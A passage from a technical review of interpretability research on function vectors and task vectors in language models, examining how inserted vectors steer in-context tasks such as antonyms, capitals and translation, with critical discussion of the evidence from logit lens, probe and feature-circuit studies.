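The zero-shot baselines are low mainly because the prompt gives no hint of what to do. If the prompt has only "Sunday" after the Q, GPT-J repeats "Sunday" after the A. Todd and colleagues made one vector from pairs in which the second item follows the first, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", and another from pairs in the reverse order. Given "Sunday", GPT-J answers "Monday" with the first vector and "Saturday" with the second. Given "z", it answers "a" with the first and "y" with the second. Since the prompt is the same each time, the vector must cause the difference.

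Some of these examples are weak evidence that the "next" vector has an effect, because GPT-J already answers "Monday" with "Tuesday" and "seven" with "eight" without it. The "previous" vector is a better test because it changes these answers to "Sunday" and "six".

Accuracy is higher with shuffled labels than in the zero-shot setting, but the test is easier because the prompt still shows what kind of answer is expected. Even GPT-J's average residual-stream state, which does little for zero-shot prompts, raised accuracy to 79.5% with shuffled labels, only 11 points below the function vector. The zero-shot column therefore better measures how much of the task the heads carry on their own.

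Scores also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a separate set of zero-shot measurements on GPT-J, the vector scored 83.2% on capitals, 70.5% on capitalization, 48.2% on antonyms, 47.0% on plurals, 44.7% on French and 19.7% on past tenses. In four of the five sentence frames, however, the past-tense vector scored between 49% and 67%. The scoring there is more lenient about where the answer appears, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a poor zero-shot score can be due to the receiving prompt as much as to the vector.

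The six tasks are fairly easy. On 34 other tasks, average zero-shot accuracy with the vector was about ten points lower, at 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 (70B). On prompts with shuffled labels, average accuracy with the vector was 80.4% and 93.0%, respectively. The 34 tasks include choosing an item from a list, finding the person named in a sentence and giving the country of a landmark. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on zero-shot prompts for synonyms, an athlete's sport, the sentiment of a film review and putting a first letter in lower case.

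To see how much the effect depends on layout, Todd and colleagues tested the vectors from the Q and A prompts in 20 other templates. Some replaced the letters with "question" and "answer" or "In" and "Out", one used "x" and "f(x)", and others changed only line breaks or separators. Adding the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy over the six tasks from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts and from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts with shuffled labels. These accuracies are 17.5 and 14.6 points lower than with the original template, and the standard deviations are large (16.7 and 13.8 points), so Todd and colleagues are a little generous in calling the results similar. Most of the effect carries over to the new layouts, but part of it seems to depend on the original one.

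*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similar loss for Spanish. Nadaf moved English-Spanish vectors between eight templates in Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy was 0.83 within the same template and 0.66 across templates. Those vectors are differences between whole residual-stream states, though, and every template contains a keyword for the task, which makes the transfer easier.

### What the percentages count

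In all of these tests, Todd and colleagues counted only the queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples. Suppose a model translates 60 of 100 words correctly with ten examples, and 30 of those 60 correctly with the vector alone. The reported accuracy is then 50%, although the model with the vector has correctly translated only 30 of the 100 words, plus any it gets right among the other 40. The figures are therefore best read as the share of the model's few-shot performance that the vector reproduces.

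The effect persists without this filter. When Todd and colleagues reran GPT-J's zero-shot test on all queries, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and was about the same on the rest. The filter matters more when comparing models, because Llama 2 (70B) presumably solves more queries with ten examples than GPT-J does. Its 83.8% was therefore probably measured on a larger and harder set of words, and the gap between the two models may be wider than the table shows.

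The main tests also score only the first token of the answer. This makes no difference for antonyms, since every answer is a single token, but for translation it can overstate or understate accuracy. The dataset's French word for "advertisement" is "publicité", so a model that begins with "pub" gets full credit even if it would have gone on to write a different word. The dataset keeps only one translation per word, so a model that begins with "annonce", which is also correct, is marked wrong. Errors of this second kind may be common. Todd and colleagues did remove words that are nearly the same in both languages, so a model can't score by copying the English. The sentence frames don't give credit for a partial match, because the whole French word has to appear, and the French vector still reached 41.7% to 51.2% in four of the five. First-token scoring is therefore unlikely to account for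 much of the effect.

### Adding each head's output at its own layer

A skeptic might suspect that the sum of several heads' outputs, inserted at a single layer, has effects that the same outputs would not have in their normal places. The version in which Todd and colleagues add each head's average at that head's own layer tests this. The state after layer $k$ becomes

$$h'_k = h_k + \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A,\ \ell = k} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

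for every layer $k$ that contains one of the selected heads. If a layer has two of them, it receives the sum of both averages, and a layer with none stays as it is.

In GPT-J, the separate additions matched the function vector on all six tasks with shuffled labels and on most of them with zero-shot prompts. So the effect does not depend on adding the whole sum at one layer, at least in this model.

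Even the separate version does not quite reproduce what happens in a few-shot prompt, because the averages are added to what the selected heads already write for the new prompt. The single vector's practical advantage is that an experimenter can insert it at different layers and see where it stops working.

### Replacing the whole state

Da Silva and colleagues describe function vectors and task vectors with one formula:

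$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha\, h_\ell + \lambda\, v$$

Here $v$ is the inserted vector and $\lambda$ is its strength, normally 1. For function vectors, $\alpha$ is 1, so the insertion adds the vector to the old state. For task vectors, $\alpha$ is 0, so the vector replaces the old state. Hendel and colleagues used the second method. They did not search for heads, and they took the vector from a single prompt instead of averaging over many.

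The prompts are pairs joined by an arrow, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should complete with "Yellow". The experiment tests whether the model does this in two steps, first condensing the examples into a description of the task and then applying it to the new word. If so, a description taken from one run should work in another.

The obvious way to do this is to save the state at the last arrow and insert it into a prompt that contains only "Corn →". But by then the model has already read "Corn", and the saved state might contain "Yellow" itself. Success would then show only that the answer had survived the move. Hendel and colleagues therefore ended the first prompt with a dummy query, "Plum". They saved the state at the arrow after some layer $L$, ran the model on "Corn →" alone, and overwrote the state of that arrow at the same layer. The saved state knows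 nothing of corn, so if the model now answers "Yellow", the later layers must have applied the rule to the new word. (They also tried keeping the real query and blocking attention to it, but this worked poorly.)

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models: three sizes of the original LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J. For each model, the paper used the layer $L$ that did best on a separate set of queries, which was always at an intermediate depth. With the state inserted, the models kept about 80% to 90% of their few-shot accuracy over all tasks. With the query alone, they reached only 10% to 20%.

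Translation shows how much this average can hide. The figures are the share of correct answers for the query alone, with the inserted task vector, and with the examples in the prompt:

| Model | English to Spanish: alone | Task vector | Few-shot | Spanish to English: alone | Task vector | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
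| LLaMA 30B | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

In the LLaMA models, inserting the task vector for English to Spanish works about as well as giving the model examples. In the Pythia models, it recovers between a third and two thirds of few-shot accuracy, even though these models translate nearly as well as LLaMA when given examples. Pythia does not have this problem when translating from Spanish to English. Da Silva and colleagues noticed the same weakness in function vectors, which did poorly at translating out of English in many models.

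The average also includes tasks that models could already do without examples, which left little to transfer. LLaMA 30B, for example, correctly gave the first item of a list 96% of the time with no examples and no inserted state. On some other tasks, models did better with the task vector than with examples. Pythia 12B gave the correct next letter of the alphabet 15% of the time from the query alone, 76% with examples and 96% with the task vector.

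A vector taken from one prompt might depend heavily on that prompt's examples. To check this, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different examples and dummy queries each time. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and each task formed its own cluster in a two-dimensional plot. When they read the vectors with the logit lens in LLaMA 13B, the top words for French-to-English translation included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the same task gave mostly words like "in", "and" and "the", so not every working task vector is readable this way.

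These results seem to conflict with those of Todd and colleagues, who found whole states nearly useless on zero-shot prompts. Both studies tested GPT-J. Hendel and colleagues used a whole state to raise its accuracy on capitals from 19% to 72%, close to the 80% it reaches with examples, while the average state that Todd and colleagues used brought it to only 9.5% over six tasks. The most likely reason is that Hendel and colleagues replaced the model's existing state, while Todd and colleagues added to it. A whole state contains a great deal besides the task, including everything the model needs to process an arrow or a colon. If it replaces the old state, the next layers receive something that looks normal. If it is added, they receive two full states combined, with much of the content doubled. The summed outputs of ten heads are far more selective, so adding them causes less of this problem.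 But the two studies also differ in templates, layers and test words, and only a direct comparison on the same prompts could show whether this explanation is right.

Hendel and colleagues then added examples of a competing task to the receiving prompt to find out whether the model ordinarily works from the condensed description or keeps going back to the examples. For three pairs of tasks, they gave the model examples of one task and overwrote the state at the last arrow with the task vector for the other. Given examples that turn verbs into the past tense, the model was right 96% of the time without the inserted vector. With the vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Given examples of picking the last item in a list, it was right 95% of the time, and with the vector for the first item, it picked the first 78% of the time. Given examples of naming the next letter,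 it was right 92% of the time, and with the vector for capitalizing, it capitalized 77% of the time.

Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the task vector and largely disregards the examples. This is a fair reading for the later layers, which could still attend to the examples but mostly did not return to the first task. But overwriting also deletes any information about the first task that the last token had accumulated in earlier layers, so the original vector is no longer there to counteract the inserted one. A function vector leaves the old state in place and would have to outweigh it. In the two weaker pairs, the second task failed more than a fifth of the time, which they suspect is partly due to the examples still in the prompt.

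## What the inserted vector does in the receiving model

When Todd and colleagues add the Spanish vector at layer 9, GPT-J still has about two thirds of its layers to run before it produces a word. The vector might just raise the scores of Spanish words. A capital-city vector might also work by simple addition, as in older word-embedding models. In those models, the difference between the vectors for "Paris" and "France" is close to the difference between the vectors for "Rome" and "Italy", so adding one fixed offset to a country's vector often gives a result near the vector for its capital.

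Todd and colleagues argue instead that the vector works like a function reference in a computer program, a short label that the program can pass around and use to call code stored elsewhere. Here, the code would be whatever the later layers do to get from "big" to "small". They support this with an argument about antonyms, the effect of inserting the vector late, and an attempt to rebuild the vector from the words it decodes to.

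### Why no fixed offset can produce antonyms

Suppose that adding one offset $v$ turned the vector of every word into the vector of its antonym. If $w$ stands for "big" and $w'$ for "small", the offset has to work in both directions:

$$w + v = w' \qquad \text{and} \qquad w' + v = w$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $w + 2v = w$, so $v = 0$ and $w = w'$. But "big" and "small" are different words, so no such offset exists. The same reasoning applies to any task that returns to the starting word when repeated. Seven steps of "next day" give $w + 7v = w$ and twelve steps of "next month" give $w + 12v = w$, so $v$ must again be zero.

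Function vectors do handle such tasks. The "next" vector that turned "Sunday" into "Monday" also turns "December" into "January" and "January" into "February". The "previous" vector that turned "Sunday" into "Saturday" also turns "December" into "November" and "January" into "December".

The equations require the model to land exactly on the right word, but in practice that word only has to score higher than all others. The contradiction remains under this weaker condition. A vector that acted directly on the output would add a fixed bonus to each word's score, whatever the query (apart from some rescaling in the final normalisation step). Suppose that without the vector, the model prefers repeating the query to giving its antonym, for both "big" and "small". To make it answer "big" with "small", the vector would have to give "small" a larger bonus than "big", but to make it answer "small"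 with "big", it would have to give "big" the larger bonus.

This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it requires one vector to work in both directions for the same pair of words, and Todd and colleagues report accuracy over all words, not for each pair. It also doesn't apply to tasks that run in only one direction, such as mapping countries to capitals or English to French, where a fixed offset is at least possible.

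### The effect depends on the later layers

In Llama 2 (70B), accuracy on most tasks falls sharply when Todd and colleagues add the function vector after layer 48 of 80. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the fall comes around layers 20 to 25 of 40. The vectors work best in the largest model, where the drop is also steepest. This pattern suggests that the vector does more than push the model towards certain words, since such a push should work at any layer, even the last, because the residual stream would carry it to the output. Todd and colleagues contrast function vectors with offsets from earlier work on word arithmetic inside transformers, which worked best in late layers and did little in early ones.

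So the vector needs later layers to have its effect, but it is less clear why. Those layers may carry out the task, or they may only convert a push towards certain words from the format of the middle layers into that of the output. The vector's size could also matter. The residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, so a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of the state near the top, and Todd and colleagues did not scale it up to compensate. The drop therefore rules out a direct effect on the output, but it is weaker evidence that the vector triggers a function.

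The pattern has exceptions. In GPT-J, accuracy on extractive tasks, such as picking one item from a list, stays fairly flat across layers. The answer to these tasks is already in the prompt, so the model may have less left to compute.

### Rebuilding a vector from its words

If a function vector works by pushing the model towards certain words, the logit lens should show those words, and for many tasks it does. The capital-city vector decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", the plural vector to words like "cards" and "stocks", and the past-tense vector to "received" and "changed". The antonym vector decodes to words about opposition, including "counterpart" and "negate". The French vector decodes to nonsense tokens, and the Spanish one is hardly better.

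To test whether these words do the work, Todd and colleagues built a new vector that decodes to the same words. They decoded the original vector into a distribution over the vocabulary, kept only the top $k$ words to get a distribution $Q_k$, and searched for the vector whose own decoded distribution $D(v)$ comes closest to it:

$$\hat v_k = \arg\min_v \; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_k, D(v)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. They did this once for the top 100 words and once for the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and got a near-perfect match both times. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy of GPT-J in percent with each vector added:

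| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalization | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English-French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

On four of the six tasks, the vector rebuilt from 100 words is nearly useless, so the original vector cannot work there just by favouring a short list of words. This explanation was already unlikely for most tasks. There are thousands of possible antonyms, for example, and the right one for a given query will rarely be among the top 100. The set of capitals is much smaller (197 pairs in the dataset), so 100 tokens can cover a good part of it, and the rebuilt vector reaches 58.1% on that task. We would expect this under the word-pushing account, in which the vector favours capitals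 in general and the country in the prompt determines which one. Oddly, matching the full vocabulary did worse on this task, but both figures vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points.

The recovery with the full vocabulary probably doesn't support the word account. A vector has only a few thousand entries, so matching 50,000 word scores determines most of it, and the search may have found a vector close to the original. The French results suggest this too. The top words of the French vector are nonsense, so they can hardly be the reason GPT-J translates, yet the vector rebuilt from the full vocabulary keeps 42.0 of the original 44.7 points.

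Todd and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring how much inserting the vector changes the log-probability of individual tokens. When the query is "South Africa", the capital-city vector raises the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7, a factor of about 110 with natural logarithms. Among the words in the vector itself, "London" gains the most, but it rises by only 1.3, a factor of less than four. When the query is "Syria", "Damascus" rises by 4.9 and "London" by 2.2.

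A fixed push can't explain these numbers, even for capitals. Under a fixed push, the difference between two words' gains would be the same for every query. "Pretoria" gained 3.4 more than "London" with South Africa, so "Pretoria" should have gained about 5.6 with Syria. That would have been the largest gain, above "Damascus", but the five tokens that gained most all belong to Syrian cities. The later layers must be combining the vector with the query.

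The vector seems to promote cities in the queried country generally, not just the capital. Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley gain nearly as much as Pretoria, and Aleppo and Raqqa gain nearly as much as Damascus. The model may then choose the capital because it already favored that city. Similarly, for "static", the antonym vector raises "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic", all reasonable opposites. For "wolf", GPT-J with the French vector gives a wrong answer, but the beginning of "loup" still gains more than any other token. These are selected queries from three tasks, so they show that the effect can be specific to the query, but not how often it is.

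### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf tested the word account on newer models and more tasks. If a vector works by strengthening an answer already in the residual stream, the logit lens should show that answer wherever the vector succeeds. Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens shows the answer and the vector still fails, but cases where the vector succeeds and the lens doesn't show the answer were more common.

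The study covers 12 tasks with 60 to 95 word pairs each: antonyms, synonyms, category words (such as "animal" for "dog"), capitals, English-Spanish translation, colors of objects, past tenses, plurals, capitalization, first letters, reversed words and reversed sentiment. It uses the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which makes 72 combinations of task and model.

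Each of Nadaf's vectors is a difference between whole states at the last token, not a sum of head outputs:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}\big(h_\ell \mid \text{few-shot}\big) - \operatorname{mean}\big(h_\ell \mid \text{zero-shot}\big)$$

The inserted vector is the difference between two mean activations over the same 15 inputs, one with five worked examples before each input and one without. Subtracting removes much of what the two kinds of prompt share, but the vector keeps any effect of having examples at all, whichever component produced it. The results are therefore evidence about inserted task signals in general, and only indirectly about attention heads.

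Nadaf added each vector to zero-shot prompts at many layers and strengths, and counted an answer as correct if it appeared within a few generated tokens, usually five. For comparison, Nadaf ran the same prompts without the vector, applied the logit lens at every layer, and recorded how often the first token of the answer was among the top ten. With a threshold of 10% for both measures, the vector and the lens succeed together in 58 of the 72 combinations, and both fail in one. In three, all on Mistral, the lens succeeds and the vector fails. In the remaining ten, the vector works although the lens finds almost nothing:

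| Model | Task | Accuracy with vector, mean of 8 templates | Best template | Logit lens | Trained probe | Probe control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Base | Capital | 0.665 | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
| Llama Base | Category word | 0.085 | 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| Llama Base | First letter | 0.357 | 0.46 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| Llama Base | Color | 0.357 | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 |
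| Llama Instruct | First letter | 0.777 | 0.96 | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 |
| Gemma Instruct | First letter | 0.748 | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Gemma Instruct | Color | 0.575 | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
| Mistral Instruct | Capital | 0.265 | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 |
| Mistral Instruct | Color | 0.688 | 0.88 | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 |
| Mistral Instruct | Synonym | 0.367 | 0.44 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

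The study's most quoted gaps, such as 0.88 against 0.056 for capitals, use the best of eight templates. If scores were averaged over the templates instead, category words in Llama Base would not pass the threshold. Nadaf writes that steering matched or beat the lens on every task and model, but the detailed figures contain exceptions, such as Spanish in Mistral Base, where the lens scores 1.00 and the best vector 0.92.

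The lens readings come from runs without the vector, which affects how to interpret the comparison. After the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output, so a low reading there mostly means that the model was not about to give the answer by itself. The ten cases show that a vector can do more than amplify an answer already readable with the lens, but they don't show that the answer stays unreadable after the vector is inserted.

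On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens decoded directly from a vector were correct answers to the task, even where accuracy was above 90%. The past-tense vector in Llama, for example, decodes to fragments like "deo" and "aday". Nadaf presents this as an extension of what Todd and colleagues found, but their vectors did decode to past-tense verbs and plural nouns. The method may explain the difference, since head outputs consist largely of material from the example answers.

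Depth better supports the idea that the vector starts a process. In Llama Base, the best layer for inserting the capital-city vector was on average between the sixth and seventh of 32. For plurals it was the eighth, while the lens first finds plurals at layer 24. Across all combinations where Nadaf could measure both the best insertion layer and the layer where the lens first finds the output, the median distance between them was 12 layers.

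Changing the wording of the prompt reduced accuracy more for Spanish than for any other task. On the other eight tasks where the vectors worked in Llama Base, accuracy was at most 0.10 lower across templates than within the same template. Across all six models, vectors that worked better in their own template also tended to work better in others (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93). The similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted how well they worked across templates.

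### Could a better decoder have found the answer?

The logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer, so it could miss an answer stored differently. A tuned lens corrects for this with a small trained adjustment at each layer. Nadaf's version rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. It made the answer readable in only one of 14 cases, first letters in Llama Instruct, and only barely (from 0.047 to 0.128). The paper doesn't reconcile this count of 14 with the ten in the main comparison.

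Restricting the lens to separate coordinates weakens a negative result. A lens that can't rotate the state will miss any answer that the model has stored along different directions, so its failure is only weak evidence that the answer is absent. Nadaf instead calls the restriction conservative and argues that it makes a negative result stronger.

As a more rigorous check, Nadaf trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict the answer from the zero-shot state and tested it on unseen inputs. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on randomly reassigned answers, so it could score only by guessing likely answers. The probe beat the control by a clear margin in five of the ten cases, most clearly for first letters in Gemma Instruct. For capitals in Llama Base, the probe did best at layer 2, so some information about the capital seems to be available very early, in a form that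 the output layer can't decode.

The other five cases are much weaker evidence than Nadaf's description of them as invisible to every decoder suggests. Three of them concern colors. The task has only about eight colors, so ten guesses will nearly always include the right one, and the control does slightly better than the real probe. The test therefore provides no evidence about colors either way. The probe also misses answers that are clearly present. On past tenses in Mistral Base, it scores 0.00 where the logit lens scores 1.00, probably because each verb has its own past tense, so the right answers for the test words never occurred in training.

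### Differences between model families

Nadaf also applied the logit lens to runs with the inserted vector. In Mistral Instruct, the vector for colors raised the reading from 0.012 to 0.918. In Llama Base, the readings stayed near zero for capitals (at most 0.078) and first letters (at most 0.035), even though the vectors worked. Nadaf proposes that in Mistral the vector writes the answer into the residual stream in readable form, while in Llama and Gemma it changes what later heads attend to or how later MLPs respond.

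However, the low readings in Llama are hard to reconcile with its correct answers. If they include the last layer, as the readings without the vector do, the model's next token was almost never the answer, and the correct answers must have come later in the generated text. This is possible because Nadaf searches several tokens for the answer but checks the lens only for the first. First letters pose a further problem because Nadaf looks for the token of a bare letter, but a model that continues "The first letter of apple is" would normally produce a token that includes the space before the letter. These mismatches may explain at least some of the gap.

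The model families do not divide cleanly. In Mistral Instruct, the lens reading for capitals rose by only 0.078, much as in Llama. In both versions of Llama, the vectors tended to work better on tasks where the lens reading rose more, with correlations above 0.8, so Llama's vectors do make answers readable on many tasks. Patching whole states between runs with vectors from different templates also separates Llama from Gemma Instruct, although the two are supposed to share a mechanism. The families may well differ, but the two-mechanism proposal is still a hypothesis.

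### Components that detect and execute the task

None of these experiments identifies which components in the later layers respond to the vector. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for such components in Gemma-1 2B, a small open model with 18 layers. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as names of countries.

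They started with a task vector, here the average residual-stream state at the arrows in prompts like "hot → cold", which they added to zero-shot prompts. Running this vector directly through the autoencoder gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant. They therefore adjusted the feature weights to keep the model's error on the task low, with a penalty for each feature that stayed active. This removed about 70% of the features and kept the vector's effect.

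Some of the remaining features were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of their activity falls on the arrows, just before the model has to answer. They are also active in ordinary text. The antonym feature activates on "and" in phrases like "tropical and temperate", before the second word has appeared, and a feature for translation into English activates on the opening bracket after a foreign phrase, as in "la ciudad dorada (the golden city)". Adding one of these features to a zero-shot prompt usually helped with one task and did not affect unrelated ones. Translation tasks were the main exception, because they share a feature and seem to encode the language separately.

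The model has learned a feature from ordinary text that leads it to predict an opposite after "hot and". The inserted vector activates the same feature in a prompt that otherwise gives no reason to predict an opposite.

Kharlapenko and colleagues traced the activation of these execution features in a normal few-shot prompt to task-detection features, which become active when the text has just completed an instance of the task. Almost 97% of the detection features' activity falls on the example outputs, such as "cold" after "hot →". They work best at layer 11, one layer before the execution features. Disabling them while holding attention patterns fixed made the matching execution features much weaker. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and putting verbs into the "-ing" form.

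The order fits what the function-vector heads do in other models. They read mainly from the example outputs, where the task has just been completed, and write to the last token, where the model is about to carry it out again. Inserting a vector into a zero-shot prompt would then supply the result of the detection step without running it. But this connection is an inference, because Kharlapenko and colleagues worked with whole states and did not look for function-vector heads.

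They also tested how separate the tasks are by disabling the most important features for one task until the model had lost most of its ability to do it. Performance on other tasks fell little unless they were closely related to the first. A cruder test, which subtracted single execution features from few-shot prompts, also reduced performance on unrelated tasks.

The term "execution" slightly overstates what the study shows. The features mark that an antonym should come next and make the model more likely to give one, but the study does not trace how the remaining layers get from "hot" to "cold". It searched for circuits only in layers 10 to 17 of one small model. It also assumes that the model recognises a task it already knows rather than learning a new one from the examples.

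### The vector selects an ability

The experimenter adds the same vector whether the query is "big" or "static". Averaging over prompts has removed most of the information about particular words, so the vector can't contain a list of opposites. The link between "static" and "dynamic" has to come from the model's weights. The vector can only make the model use this link, which the model must already have.

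Nadaf's figures fit this well. In each of the six models, the tasks with higher zero-shot accuracy were also the ones where the vectors did better, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Part of this is built in, since a model that answers correctly without the vector has a head start. Accuracy with five examples is a better guide to what a model can do when it knows what the task is:

| Task and model | Zero-shot | Five examples | Zero-shot with vector |
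|---|---|---|---|
| Category word, Llama Base | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.085 |
| Category word, Llama Instruct | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.412 |
| Category word, Gemma Base | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.902 |
| Capital, Llama Base | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.665 |
| Capitalization, Mistral Base | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.030 |
| Reversed word, Llama Base | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.028 |
| Color, Gemma Base | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.522 |

Accuracy with the vector follows each model's few-shot accuracy most clearly on category words, where the match is almost exact and all three rows use the same method and word pairs. Instruction tuning raised Llama's few-shot score on this task, and accuracy with the vector rose too. On capitals, Llama Base answers hardly any prompts correctly unaided, although it contains the information needed for most of them, and inserting the vector gets it to produce those answers.

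Colors in Gemma Base are an exception, because the vector does far better than five examples. The vector is unlikely to have taught the model what color things are. There are so few possible answers that simply making color words more likely would produce many correct ones, and Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and strengths, which inflates the vector's score. The few-shot score may also be low because of the format of the examples, not because the model lacks the knowledge.

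A transfer may fail because the vector does not carry the task or because the receiving model cannot do the task. An experimenter needs the receiving model's few-shot score on the same words to tell these causes apart.

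## Translation: separating the target language from the meaning

An English-Spanish vector could carry a signal to keep a word's meaning, a signal to write Spanish, or both. The prompts used to create the vector always require both, so a correct Spanish answer can't show which signals it contains. A vector that carried only the signal to write Spanish might be enough if the model can infer that a Spanish word after an English one should be its translation. To tell the two signals apart, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

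### The output language comes before the word

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, took an early step in this direction, using whole residual-stream states instead of head outputs. Their prompts give five translated words, each labelled with the name of its language, and end on a new word. In one run, Llama 2 (7B) might translate "book" from German to Italian, and in another, "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt at the same layer. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the most likely answer depended on the layer:

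| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Patches in the first twelve layers change nothing, because the state at the last token doesn't yet depend on the languages or the word. In the middle layers, the state already encodes the output language, but later layers still have to retrieve the word from the prompt that receives the patch. After these middle layers, the state encodes both.

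This order doesn't prove that the model stores meaning separately from language. The model might select Italian first and then use a mapping that works only from German to Italian. Dumas and colleagues therefore patched a different token, the last one of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upwards. The model produced "book" in Chinese when the patch started at layer 15 or earlier. But this would also happen if the patched state represented the German word "Buch", since the model can translate from German too.

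To rule that out, they averaged the states for one concept over five pairs of languages. If each state is the sum of a meaning $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging preserves the meaning and blurs only the language parts. It raised the probability of the right Chinese word. If meaning and language were inseparable, the average would be a jumble of five different words, and the model should translate it worse. Averaging over several prompts with the same two languages did not raise the probability.

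However, one of the five input languages was Chinese, which was also the language of the answer, so some of the gain may come from that overlap. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by having the model write definitions in English and French from states averaged over other languages. These definitions were about as good as, or better than, those it wrote when given the word itself. Averaging also improved translation in other models, including Llama 2 (70B) and the multilingual Aya 23. All of these experiments use simple words.

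### One language pair, ten target languages

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested whether a function vector from one language pair also affects others. In each of three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and the multilingual Tiny Aya), they built three vectors in the standard way, one each from English-French, English-German and English-Spanish word pairs. They added each vector to zero-shot prompts with 120 new English words and looked up the correct translations in ten languages: French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi.

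Because the residual stream grows from layer to layer, they scaled the vector to the length of the state it joins:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

They did not count correct answers. They ranked all tokens by probability and measured how many places the first token of the correct translation climbed:

$$\Delta\mathrm{rank} = \mathrm{rank}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{rank}_{\text{after}}$$

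The correct token moved up the ranking in all ten languages, and the effect was strongest in the middle layers regardless of the vector. Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese gained the most places, mainly because their words started much lower than Spanish or French words, which were already fairly high and had less room to rise.

A translated word can rise in rank without becoming likely enough for the model to produce it. Laiyk and colleagues note that a token that moves from rank 10,000 to 5,000 still has almost no chance of appearing in the output. Such gains can also dominate an average. If one word climbs from 10,000 to 5,000 and another from 2 to 1, the mean gain is about 2,500 places, nearly all of it from the word that the model still won't produce. The study doesn't report how a random vector, or a vector for an unrelated task, changes the same ranks. Any insertion that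 made the model less certain of its usual answer might raise some very unlikely tokens.

The tokens that gained the most probability are better evidence, because they are related to the query. For "password", the largest gain in Gemma was 0.112, for "parola", the start of an Italian expression for it. None of the three vectors came from Italian, so the vector must have done more than favor its own target language. The Spanish "contraseña" gained 0.029 and the Russian word 0.007. In Llama, the effect was spread over several languages but very unevenly, with "contraseña" gaining 0.214 and the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words about 0.005 or less.

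The vector also promotes English words. For "fridge", Gemma's list starts with "refrigerator", and for "spoon" it includes "ladle" and "shovel" alongside the Russian, Portuguese and Spanish words. The vector's effect is evidently a little broader than translation, since it promotes words close in meaning to the query in any language.

The three vectors also come from similar sets of heads. Of the ten heads with the highest scores for each direction, eight were common to all directions in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya.

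Laiyk and colleagues then tried the reverse operation and removed the vector's direction from the residual stream. With $u = v/\lVert v\rVert$, the new state is

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot u)\,u$$

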